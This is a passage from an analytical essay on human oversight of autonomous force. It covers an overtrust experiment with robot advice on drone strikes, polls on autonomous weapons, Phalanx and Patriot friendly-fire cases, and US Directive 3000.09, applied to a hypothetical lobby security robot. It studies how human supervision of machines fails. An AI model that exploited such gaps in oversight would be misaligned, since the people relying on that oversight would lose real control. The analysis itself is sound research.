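People who distrust the robot's judgement may want a guard to approve each push, or at least to be able to stop it. This helps only if the guard is willing to disagree with the robot. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024) tested whether people would disagree with an AI in a simulated drone war, after reminding them that their mistakes could kill children.

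Each trial worked like this:

1. Eight greyscale pictures of places flashed by, each for 0.65 seconds. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians.
2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. There was no time limit.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. Its advice was random, but participants did not know this.
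4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The first experiment had 135 participants and used a life-sized humanoid robot, which was either physically present or projected on a screen. The second was online, with 423 participants. In both, the robot described itself as fallible.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
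| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

If people in the second experiment had deferred to the robot every time it disagreed with them, they would have been right about 35 per cent of the time. They were actually right 41.3 per cent of the time, which is not much better, so the robot's random advice had removed most of the benefit of their own knowledge.

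The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, its physical presence had no clear effect. In the second, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that gave advice in a text box. Making the robot look plain would therefore do little to keep the guard sceptical.

People deferred to the robot more often when they thought it was intelligent, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants changed their minds at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence, and not just to get along with it. Another experiment in *HRI '22*, with 103 people, similarly found that participants went along with a majority of robots when they were unsure of the answer, but that peer pressure from robots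 did not make them conform. They conformed least often to groups of robots and most often to mixed groups of robots and humans, which could matter if the guard's supervisor tends to side with the robot.

The participants may have been reasonable to give way to the robot, as people often are when someone seems to know better. They were unsure of their own answers, they never learned whether they had been right, and the experimenters had introduced the robot as a partner that would help them. They were still thinking for themselves, since they were more willing to change wrong answers than right ones, and more reluctant to give way when they had first seen civilians. But a guard could easily be in the same position. The robot's owners will have told her that it is good at its job, and when she lets it push someone, she may never find out whether he was attacking anybody.

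To see what this could mean in the lobby, suppose the robot wrongly decides to push 1,000 people, and the guard has time to stop each push. Suppose also that her judgement is as good as the participants' was in the second experiment, and that she gives way as often as they did:

- Cases she would recognise as harmless on her own: 1,000 × 0.65 = 650
- Cases in which she would still disagree after learning the robot's verdict: 650 × 0.33 ≈ 215
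- Mistaken pushes that would go ahead: 1,000 − 215 = 785

Her deference would therefore remove about two-thirds of the protection she could have given. The true share might be lower, because participants were more reluctant to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian, or higher, because she would have only a few seconds. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures and recommend testing soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

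They suggest making people think for a while before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In the drone experiment, however, participants had already thought about the picture and committed to an answer before the robot advised them, and most still deferred to it. It would be hard to give advice only on request to a guard supervising the robot, because she learns its judgement when it moves towards someone.

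Practice on cases with known answers might work better. The association could mix recordings of harmless scenes into the guard's alarms and tell her afterwards which ones the robot had got wrong. This would give her the feedback that Holbrook's participants lacked and show the association how often she catches the robot's mistakes.

A guard who steers the robot herself and gets no advice from it would avoid this problem, though she would make her own mistakes. People's preference for remote operation may therefore be sound if the operator chooses each use of force herself. If she mostly confirms the software's suggestions, the force would be close to autonomous, while people would believe that a human was in charge.

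### What acceptance ratings say about legitimacy

A high acceptance rating does not quite establish legitimacy, even in Weber's descriptive sense. Someone can accept the robot's push as she might accept a noisy lift, because she can live with it, without thinking it rightful. To measure legitimacy, researchers would have to ask whether the association had any right to put the robot there, and whether people should do as it tells them. They could not ask this about the animations, because the defender appears without anyone having installed or authorised it.

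Averages can also hide serious opposition. If half the people in a building gave the robot a 7 and the other half a 2, its average would be 4.5, which is above neutral. It would matter a great deal whether the people who gave it a 2 were scattered at random or were mostly the ones it kept pushing, so the association would need to see the riders' ratings separately.

The ratings are more useful for assessing particular arguments. The Japanese participants distinguished between mild and severe force, and between minor and deadly attacks, roughly as philosophers and judges do. A rule based on proportionality would therefore probably make sense to the people living under it, which would make it easier for them to follow and to challenge. The ratings don't prove that the distinctions are correct, any more than the referendum proved that the city's robot was just.

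A better experiment could come closer to testing whether the robot meets the standard set by public-justification theories. It would show participants both mistaken and correct pushes and tell them how often each happens. It would ask some participants to answer as residents, some as riders, and some without knowing which they would be. If only those answering as residents accepted the robot, its popularity in the building would be little evidence that riders had reason to put up with it. If all three groups accepted it, that would be some evidence that the risk was fair. But people who imagine being shoved may underestimate how much they would mind, so the association should also ask riders who have been shoved.

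## Surveys of public opinion on armed robots

National polls include far more people than the experiments did, but nearly all of them are about weapons of war. Respondents also judge whether to allow a type of machine, not whether a robot acted well in one rescue, so the polls are more like the association's vote in March than the ratings of defending robots in videos.

### Recent national polls

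*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Some uses were fairly harmless, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The most extreme was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

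In every country, the defence system had the lowest average of the six, but only the British average, 3.89, fell below the neutral point of 4. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people are most uneasy about lethal force without human oversight. They are probably right, but the six descriptions differ in other ways. For example, the defence system certainly destroys something, while an AI that suggests "attack options" may never lead to a death. A cleaner test would describe the same defence system twice, with a person approving each shot in only one version.

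A favourable view of AI in general was the best predictor of approval. Other things being equal, people who rated AI's benefits to society two points higher on a 7-point scale rated the military uses about 0.9 points higher. People who were two points more hawkish rated them only about 0.3 points higher. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to average approval across all six uses, though it lowered approval of the automatic defence system.

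The questions about AI's benefits covered topics like economic growth and communication between parties and voters, which have little to do with whether a weapon hits the right people. Similarly, if residents voted for the lobby robot because they expected AI to make the country richer, their approval would be poor evidence that the robot was safe for delivery riders.

#### The five-country poll

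Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (1 June 2026) charted views on AI and human control of weapons in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The data almost certainly come from a poll that the British company Public First conducted for Politico on 6–9 February, which covered the same countries and subject. According to Polskie Radio, 10,289 adults took part online. Walkden (2026) reports in *New Polling for POLITICO* that the British sample was 2,042.

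In Germany, 33 per cent of poll respondents thought the government should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if the systems were less transparent. Press reports differ on the level of support in the other four countries. Kommersant's *Politico* reports 26 per cent, while Torre News' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) puts it at no more than 22 per cent. In all five countries, more people wanted humans to decide, from 47 per cent in Germany to 57 per cent in the United Kingdom.

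This question asks people to accept a machine's decision and less transparency together, so someone who would accept an autonomous weapon only if its workings were open has no good answer. To test the three-part claim, pollsters would have to ask separately about an open system and one whose workings are kept secret.

Torre News suggests that German opinion may have shifted considerably, because a campaign group's poll in 2021 found only 19 per cent in favour. But Germans' answers vary with the question, even in surveys a few months apart. In June 2025, acatech's *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI* (2025) reported that three in five Germans rejected the use of AI to control autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the average German rating of the automatic defence system was not below neutral. The word "defence" may explain part of the difference, since it suggests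 that someone else attacked first.

#### American polls

American results vary in the same way. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39 per cent supported it. In a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, described by ITIF (2026), 49 per cent supported a middle option of researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment. Some people who supported development in the Gallup poll may therefore have wanted their country to know how to build such weapons but not to use them.

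In a poll from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a much larger majority, 75 per cent, agreed that lethal decisions in war should involve "meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI systems" (Rocco, *New Poll*). But "meaningful human judgment" could mean approving each shot, watching with a stop button, or writing the rules beforehand. The residents' association could claim to have used meaningful judgement in March. The poll shows that most respondents want humans involved, but not whether they would accept delegating the decision to a machine.

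Many respondents probably had little information when they answered. In a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026).

None of these questions is about armed police robots. The nine-country survey did cover AI in policing, which Jungherr (2026) discusses alongside military AI in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*. He calls public opinion an "enabling condition" for such uses because policy depends on a permissive public. His claim is about what governments are able to do, and so about legitimacy in Weber's sense.

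### Earlier surveys

Arkin, who later designed the ethical governor, helped run one of the first surveys on the subject. Moshkina and Arkin (2007), in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, asked about a human soldier, a robot that a soldier controls, and a robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. When they asked which roles were acceptable for the autonomous robot, they specified that it would follow the same rules of engagement as a soldier. The table shows the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed that each was acceptable:

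| | Soldier | Robot controlled by a soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average across situations that involve killing | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Acceptance falls as control passes from the soldier to the machine, by an amount that depends on the job. Acceptance of the autonomous robot was only 6 points lower than that of the soldier for reconnaissance, but 48 points lower for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people dislike using robots where they expect force against non-combatants, as they might in a lobby.

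These percentages are probably too high for the general population. The 430 participants were volunteers, and more than half had experience of robotics research. People with no robotics, military or policymaking experience were less favourable, and only 25 per cent of them accepted the autonomous robot in situations that involved killing. Another 87 people did not finish the survey, and many of them stopped at the questions about acceptable roles. Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable, in which case the results leave out some of the strongest opponents.

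Participants also said whom they would hold responsible if the autonomous robot killed someone by mistake. Seventy-seven per cent assigned significant responsibility to senior commanders, 71 per cent to the designer and 41 per cent to the robot itself. Most evidently thought that someone was responsible. Sparrow could reply that they were blaming people who did not deserve it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, commissioned the best-known international polls from Ipsos in 2017 and 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) gives the 2018 wording. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". It contrasted these weapons with current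 drones, whose targets humans choose, and then asked respondents for their views.

Across 26 countries, 61 per cent were opposed, compared with 56 per cent a year earlier. Part of this change could be due to the countries polled, because Ipsos added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018. Figures from Ipsos (2019) show how much countries differed:

| Country | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
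| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 11% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Japan | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Supporters were a small minority in all six countries, but more than a third of Japanese respondents took neither side. The question left out what the weapons would be for, how often they would make mistakes, and what an army would use instead. The mention of the United Nations' moral concerns may have made people more doubtful, though it accurately explained why the subject was under discussion.

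A survey by the Open Roboethics initiative asked people to compare autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones. It drew over 1,000 responses from 54 countries, and respondents were reluctant to endorse autonomous weapons. The headline of Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* goes too far, because the sample averaged only about 20 volunteers per country and did not represent those countries' populations.

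### When opposition weakens

The political scientist Michael Horowitz objected that such polls ask about autonomous weapons without context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he used two survey experiments to test whether Americans' answers depended on the circumstances. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers is evidence that the added information affected them.

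In his first experiment, Horowitz asked people whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons. They were significantly more supportive if they had reason to fear that other countries or non-state groups were developing them. In the second, he asked about using the weapons, and people were much more willing when this would protect American troops. He concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that nobody should make confident claims about what the public thinks of a technology it hardly knows.

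The Gallup poll found a similar pattern nine years later. Americans' views of AI weapons changed once they believed another country was building them. Matching a rival is a different kind of reason from protecting troops. A person can think a weapon is wrong and still want her country to have it if an enemy does, much as someone who favours banning handguns might buy one in a town where everybody else is armed. An increase in support for this reason does not show that people's moral views have changed.

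Protecting troops is closer to defending the resident, because somebody would be harmed if the machine did nothing. But the soldiers may be the attackers in an unjust war, in which case the people shooting at them are not liable to be killed. The respondents were also Americans thinking about American lives. If researchers told respondents that the weapons would protect an enemy's troops, or foreign civilians, the answers could show whether people value defence in general or mainly the defence of their own side.

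The political scientists Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined the reasons for opposition more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024). In an experiment with a large sample of Americans, they considered three worries: that autonomous weapons are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Support depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more or fewer mistakes than human-controlled ones. There was only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to be opposed.

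So opposition weakens when people believe that machines make fewer mistakes. This counts against citing the polls in support of Sparrow's objection from respect, because making fewer mistakes does not make a machine more respectful. It is also hard to reconcile with Ipsos's 2018 poll, in which about two-thirds of opponents agreed that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. People may choose a principled statement from a list without considering whether they would still hold to it if a machine spared more civilians.

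Some opposition seems to be principled. The nine-country survey measured it with three statements, including that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. People who agreed more strongly with these statements were less favourable to the automatic defence system, even after Jungherr and colleagues controlled for respondents' views on AI and on military force. They also cite a 2026 study by Horowitz and Maxey, which found that some people object out of moral conviction and others because of the results they expect. Better machines would presumably persuade mainly the second group.

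Researchers also give respondents the error rates in an experiment, whereas the lobby robot's owners would have to measure their robot's error rate by testing it. If the association told residents before any testing that the robot was more accurate than a guard, it might win their approval with a false claim.

### Who expects protection and who expects to be targeted

An average approval rating does not show whether people imagine the robot helping them or stopping them. Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explored this in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* by interviewing 17 US residents. None had knowingly encountered a security robot, so the interviewers showed them photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential neighbourhood, with a security robot edited into each.

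Many participants expected the robot to protect people by being there, as a guard on patrol does. One said they would normally avoid it but might go to it if somebody was harassing them. Another thought it could make a playground safer, but pointed out that it could not prevent child abuse out of its sight.

Some people thought a robot guard would be especially good for women, because it seemed less likely than a human guard to be violent towards them. This might help explain why women trusted the checkpoint robot somewhat more than men did in the study by Gallimore and colleagues.

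Participants also expected security robots to make biased judgements and to deepen social inequality, especially in communities that already suffer discrimination. Race and immigrants' experiences, such as having an accent, came up in the interviews. Participants worried about malfunctions, hacking and not knowing who controlled the robot. They could not tell whether it would decide for itself, follow a fixed plan or obey an operator. The association could relieve this last worry fairly easily by posting a notice at the entrance explaining how the robot is controlled.

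Seventeen interviews can reveal reasons that a poll would miss, but they can't show how common those reasons are. The sample also left out some of the people most likely to be targeted. Ten participants were white, four Asian, two Middle Eastern and one Hispanic. None was Black, although the interviews took place in the summer and autumn of 2020, during protests against police violence towards Black Americans. Marcu and colleagues think that undocumented immigrants were probably missing too. The interview evidence about the risk to these groups therefore comes mostly from other people's expectations.

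### Polls and the public conscience

In most political philosophy, majority approval can at best help make an arrangement legitimate. Public attitudes may have a more direct role in the law of war because of the Martens clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare and reappears in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience".

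No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so campaigners have appealed to the clause. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If no treaty settles whether a weapon is lawful, states must still respect the dictates of public conscience.
2. Polls in many countries show that most people oppose autonomous weapons.
3. Such weapons are therefore contrary to the public conscience, and states should not use them.

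Human Rights Watch defends a version of this argument in *Heed the Call* (2018), citing polls as well as the views of governments, scientists and religious leaders.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause makes public conscience a legal standard. Some read it cautiously, as only a reminder to states that customary law still applies when treaties are silent, so public disapproval cannot by itself make a weapon unlawful. Others read it more ambitiously, as making humanity and public conscience standards in their own right. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, despite decades of public protest against them.

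Horowitz's experiments raise doubts about whether polls measure public conscience. If opposition falls when the weapons protect American troops, a poll that doesn't mention the troops may not show what people would think after considering the matter. But a conscience ought to respond to some facts, including how many civilians a weapon would kill, so the findings of Rosendorf and colleagues are compatible with sincere moral judgement. Those findings do suggest that many people's consciences would not support a ban on every autonomous weapon regardless of its accuracy.

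In *Jus nascendi, robotic weapons and the Martens Clause* (2016), Asaro, who supports a ban, argues that conscience has a moral meaning that mere opinion lacks. He says a society works out what its conscience requires through public discussion, scholarship, art and individual reflection. On this view, polls are one source of evidence among several. A poll would be better evidence if people heard the arguments and the error rates before answering.

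Asaro's view makes the clause harder to refute with a survey experiment, but also harder to apply, because someone has to decide which discussions count. Campaigners and governments could each dismiss any poll that went against them as unreflective. To avoid this, both sides would have to state in advance what kind of poll they would accept.

Which public pollsters ask also matters. The 26 countries in the 2018 poll did not include Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen or Ukraine, and Jungherr and colleagues note that they surveyed nobody in an active conflict zone. People in such zones might be the most hostile to autonomous weapons, because the weapons could kill them, or the most favourable, because the weapons could defend them, and Ukrainians may well have both reasons.

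## Automatic defences in military service

Few people who answered those polls probably knew much about autonomous weapons, but some armed forces have used them for at least forty years. E-International Relations (2021) lists Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome as systems that select incoming missiles and fire without further human involvement, and describes them as relatively uncontroversial. These systems provide the longest record of machines deciding to use defensive force, although they mostly fire at objects rather than people.

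### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on the deck of a warship. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* describes it as the inner layer of a ship's defences, for missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. In automatic mode it works roughly like this:

1. A search radar detects something moving near the ship.
2. A computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship.
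3. If the object passes these checks, a second radar tracks it and the gun turns towards it.
4. The gun fires once the object is in range. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
5. The computer judges whether the target is destroyed. The gun then stops, keeps firing or turns to another target.

Phalanx classifies an object only by its movement, using the checks in step 2. It does not work out what the object is or who sent it, and it does not check for the radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. Movement is a good test at sea, because hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship at twice the speed of sound. The crew makes its decision earlier, when it puts the gun in automatic mode.

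The usual reason for leaving people out of the later decision is speed. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying low over the waves at 680 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 37 seconds (25,000 ÷ 680).

| Distance from the ship | Time left |
|---|---|
| 25 km | 37 seconds |
| 10 km | 15 seconds |
| 5 km | 7 seconds |
| 1.5 km | 2 seconds |

If the gun's range is only about 1.5 kilometres, it has two seconds to hit its target, which is too little time for anyone to aim it by hand. But an officer would have time to decide whether to fire. If she spent 15 seconds asking a nearby ship about the object, she would still have 22 seconds left, plenty of time to press a button. Several missiles arriving together could overwhelm her, but one would not.

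A better reason for leaving her out is that she would be looking at the same radar data as the computer and is unlikely to learn anything in 37 seconds that would make it wrong to shoot down the missile. MacIntosh's argument for deciding in advance therefore works better here than in the lobby.

The designers have given people a role where human judgement can help. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that a newer version of the gun lets operators see and identify a target before the gun fires. This version can fire at helicopters and fast boats, which are slower than missiles, carry people and may be harmless.

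Phalanx has hit the wrong target even when used against missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the strips, and some of its bullets hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer for giving the order to fire too early.

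Bullets that miss their target can also kill people when they fall. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that the land-based version fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air, to protect people on the base and in nearby towns. The risk is small at sea, where there is usually nobody underneath.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system whose missiles reach much further than Phalanx's bullets. It defends against aircraft as well as missiles, so its targets may have people inside. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

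On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both men on board. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not easily check with anyone else. They had about a minute, and they fired in self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

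Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. American investigators found that the system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). An officer saw the supposed missile on the screen and ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot. The people in charge could have stopped the launch but did not realise it was about to happen.

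In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the equipment used to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and poor communication between units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The crews actually faced only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, alongside about 41,000 flights by their own side. The board recommended giving operators more control.

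There were some 4,600 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so Patriot faced the same problem of rare attacks as the lobby robot. It engaged all nine missiles. If the Tornado and the F/A-18 were its only mistakes, it wrongly fired at one friendly flight in 20,500, yet nearly a fifth of its targets were friendly aircraft.

Attacks in the lobby are about ten times rarer. In the earlier example of a million encounters, a robot with Patriot's error rate would push about 49 innocent people and stop 19 attacks, so more than 70 per cent of its pushes would be mistakes. The comparison is rough, because a flight is not much like an encounter in a lobby, but it suggests that accuracy that sounds superb for a weapon could be far too low for a robot in a lobby.

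The two shootdowns also show different ways supervision can fail. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but they did so because they trusted the computer, much like the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment. In the F/A-18 shootdown, people misunderstood which decisions they had left to the machine. Training a guard to question the robot's assessments would help with the first problem, but the second calls for controls that make it obvious what the robot will do next.

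### The USS Vincennes

People can make worse mistakes without automatic fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could fire automatically, but the captain himself decided to shoot. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack him.

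The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members were telling the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectations, which is why Arkin uses the case to argue for robots that feel no fear. The captain also had nearly four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, which is more time than anyone facing the missile in the timing example would have.

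Whether a machine would have decided better depends on its rule. A machine that fired only at things that move like missiles would have spared the airliner. If the rule had been to fire at any aircraft that keeps approaching and ignores warnings, the same 290 people would have died, because the airliner did not answer the ship's radio calls. Not every human misjudged the aircraft either, since the captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had considered it no threat.

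The case also counts against the view that human decisions guarantee accountability. The Navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his service in command of the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Everyone knew who had given the order, but this affected the consequences less than Sparrow's argument might suggest.

### Friendly fire in 2026

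None of the friendly-fire losses that the US reported over Kuwait and the Gulf in 2026 is known to have involved an automatic mode. In the most serious incident, on 2 March during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the region, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, which could mean a ground-based missile battery or a fighter aircraft.

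Early rumours blamed a Patriot battery for shooting down the F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* called this the general consensus and raised questions about Patriot's software. Most of the later evidence points to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that at least one such fighter was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* argued that video of the damage was consistent with small missiles fired from behind. But neither government had confirmed which weapon was used when Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* reported on the investigation. If it was the F/A-18, a pilot presumably chose to fire, as the captain of the Vincennes did.

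On 4 December an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz. The military blamed the crash on "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). That phrase does not specify whether a pilot, a sensor or a computer picked the wrong target.

### Guns that guard borders

A few automatic defences target people, and these are much more like the lobby robot. South Korea's SGR-A1 is a machine gun with cameras and heat sensors, which Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea. According to press reports, it can detect a person, demand a password and recognise raised arms as surrender.

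Sources disagree about whether it can also shoot by itself. In 2007 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that the gun had an automatic mode, although one of the company's engineers said that a human should make the final decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could not fire automatically. The army may have bought a version without the automatic mode, or the company may have become more careful about what it said. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a gun is unable to fire by itself or its owners have chosen not to let it.

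Israel's Sentry Tech, made by the company Rafael, is a chain of machine guns in small towers along the Gaza border. Soldiers in a control room watch the camera feeds and fire the guns remotely. In 2007 Defense News reported that the army intended to keep a person involved at first but hoped eventually to run the system without a human decision on each shot. Neither gun is known to have shot anyone without a human decision, so there is no public record of how well such a gun would select targets.

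Few people have a good reason to be at these borders, so they seem like places where Burri would allow a simple machine. However, North Korean soldiers sometimes cross to defect, and farmers work near the Gaza fence. Being in a forbidden place is also weak evidence of liability, because a man walking towards a fence may be lost. A missile flying at a ship, by contrast, will kill people unless someone stops it. A gun that shoots everyone who crosses a line resembles the spring guns that courts condemned, even if every post has a warning sign.

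Leaving people out of the decision to fire is also harder to justify for a sentry gun than for Phalanx. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes more than eleven minutes to cover a kilometre, which gives an operator time to look at him, shout a warning, fire a flare or send a patrol. Boredom and cost are more likely reasons than speed for automating the gun, because soldiers find it hard to watch an empty field all night. An unarmed machine that watches the field and wakes a soldier would solve that problem.

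### The American rule

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for autonomous weapons in the American armed forces. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define those levels. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", which usually means approving each use of force. The directive does not require that approval. If it did, Phalanx would breach it, because the system can fire without a person approving each shot.

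Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before anyone develops it, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

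Weapons like Phalanx do not need the senior review, though they still have to go through testing and a legal review. To qualify for this exemption, a weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship must meet several conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can step in before it does unacceptable damage.
- Its targets are "materiel", which means equipment and not people.
- It is for local defence of a place or vehicle with people in it.
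- The attack it is meant to stop is either too fast for slower methods or large enough to overwhelm the defenders.

A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also excluded human targets from its exemption for supervised defences.

Limiting the exemption to materiel protects people less than it seems to, because in military usage materiel includes crewed aircraft such as the Tornado, which carries two people. The exemption therefore covers targets whose destruction may kill someone, as long as the weapon is aimed at the machine.

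The directive applies to non-lethal force too. If the US Army wanted a robot that decided by itself to push intruders, the senior officials would have to approve it both times, because the robot would be using physical force on people. The Pentagon therefore reviews an automatic push against a person more strictly than automatic gunfire against a missile. This seems right, because the review is about whether the machine might pick the wrong target, which is more likely when it has to judge people.

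The directive requires one of the three conditions in the claim about legitimacy, and part of another. It requires realistic testing, and a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended limits must stop or ask an operator, which is a form of sensitivity to context. It also requires transparency, but only to "relevant personnel", not to the public or the people whom the weapon might hit. It does not mention public approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having procedures, but considers it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

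#### Changes since January 2023

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest revision. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update, due at the beginning of September, and a review every year. It remains unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

The memorandum leaves commanders accountable, but its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. A week after it came out, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if testing or human judgement were cut back. The Patriot shootdowns show why allies might worry. CSIS wants the new definition to cover both weapons and separate software that chooses targets for them. Under that definition,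 an alarm system that chose whom the lobby robot pushed would be part of the weapon.

Other American policy is moving from human approval towards human supervision. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor it, and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. If that happens, the arrangement that navies accepted for missiles would spread to targets for which nobody has yet shown it works.

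### Why a lobby is harder than a ship

E-International Relations gives two reasons why anti-missile systems cause little controversy. They work within strict limits that they cannot change, and shooting at munitions raises few legal or ethical problems. The association could easily set similar limits by giving its robot a rule that the robot cannot revise. But fixed limits work for Phalanx because it can identify a missile by speed and course alone, and a robot could not identify an attacker by anything so simple.

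| | Phalanx at sea | Sentry gun at a border | Robot in the lobby |
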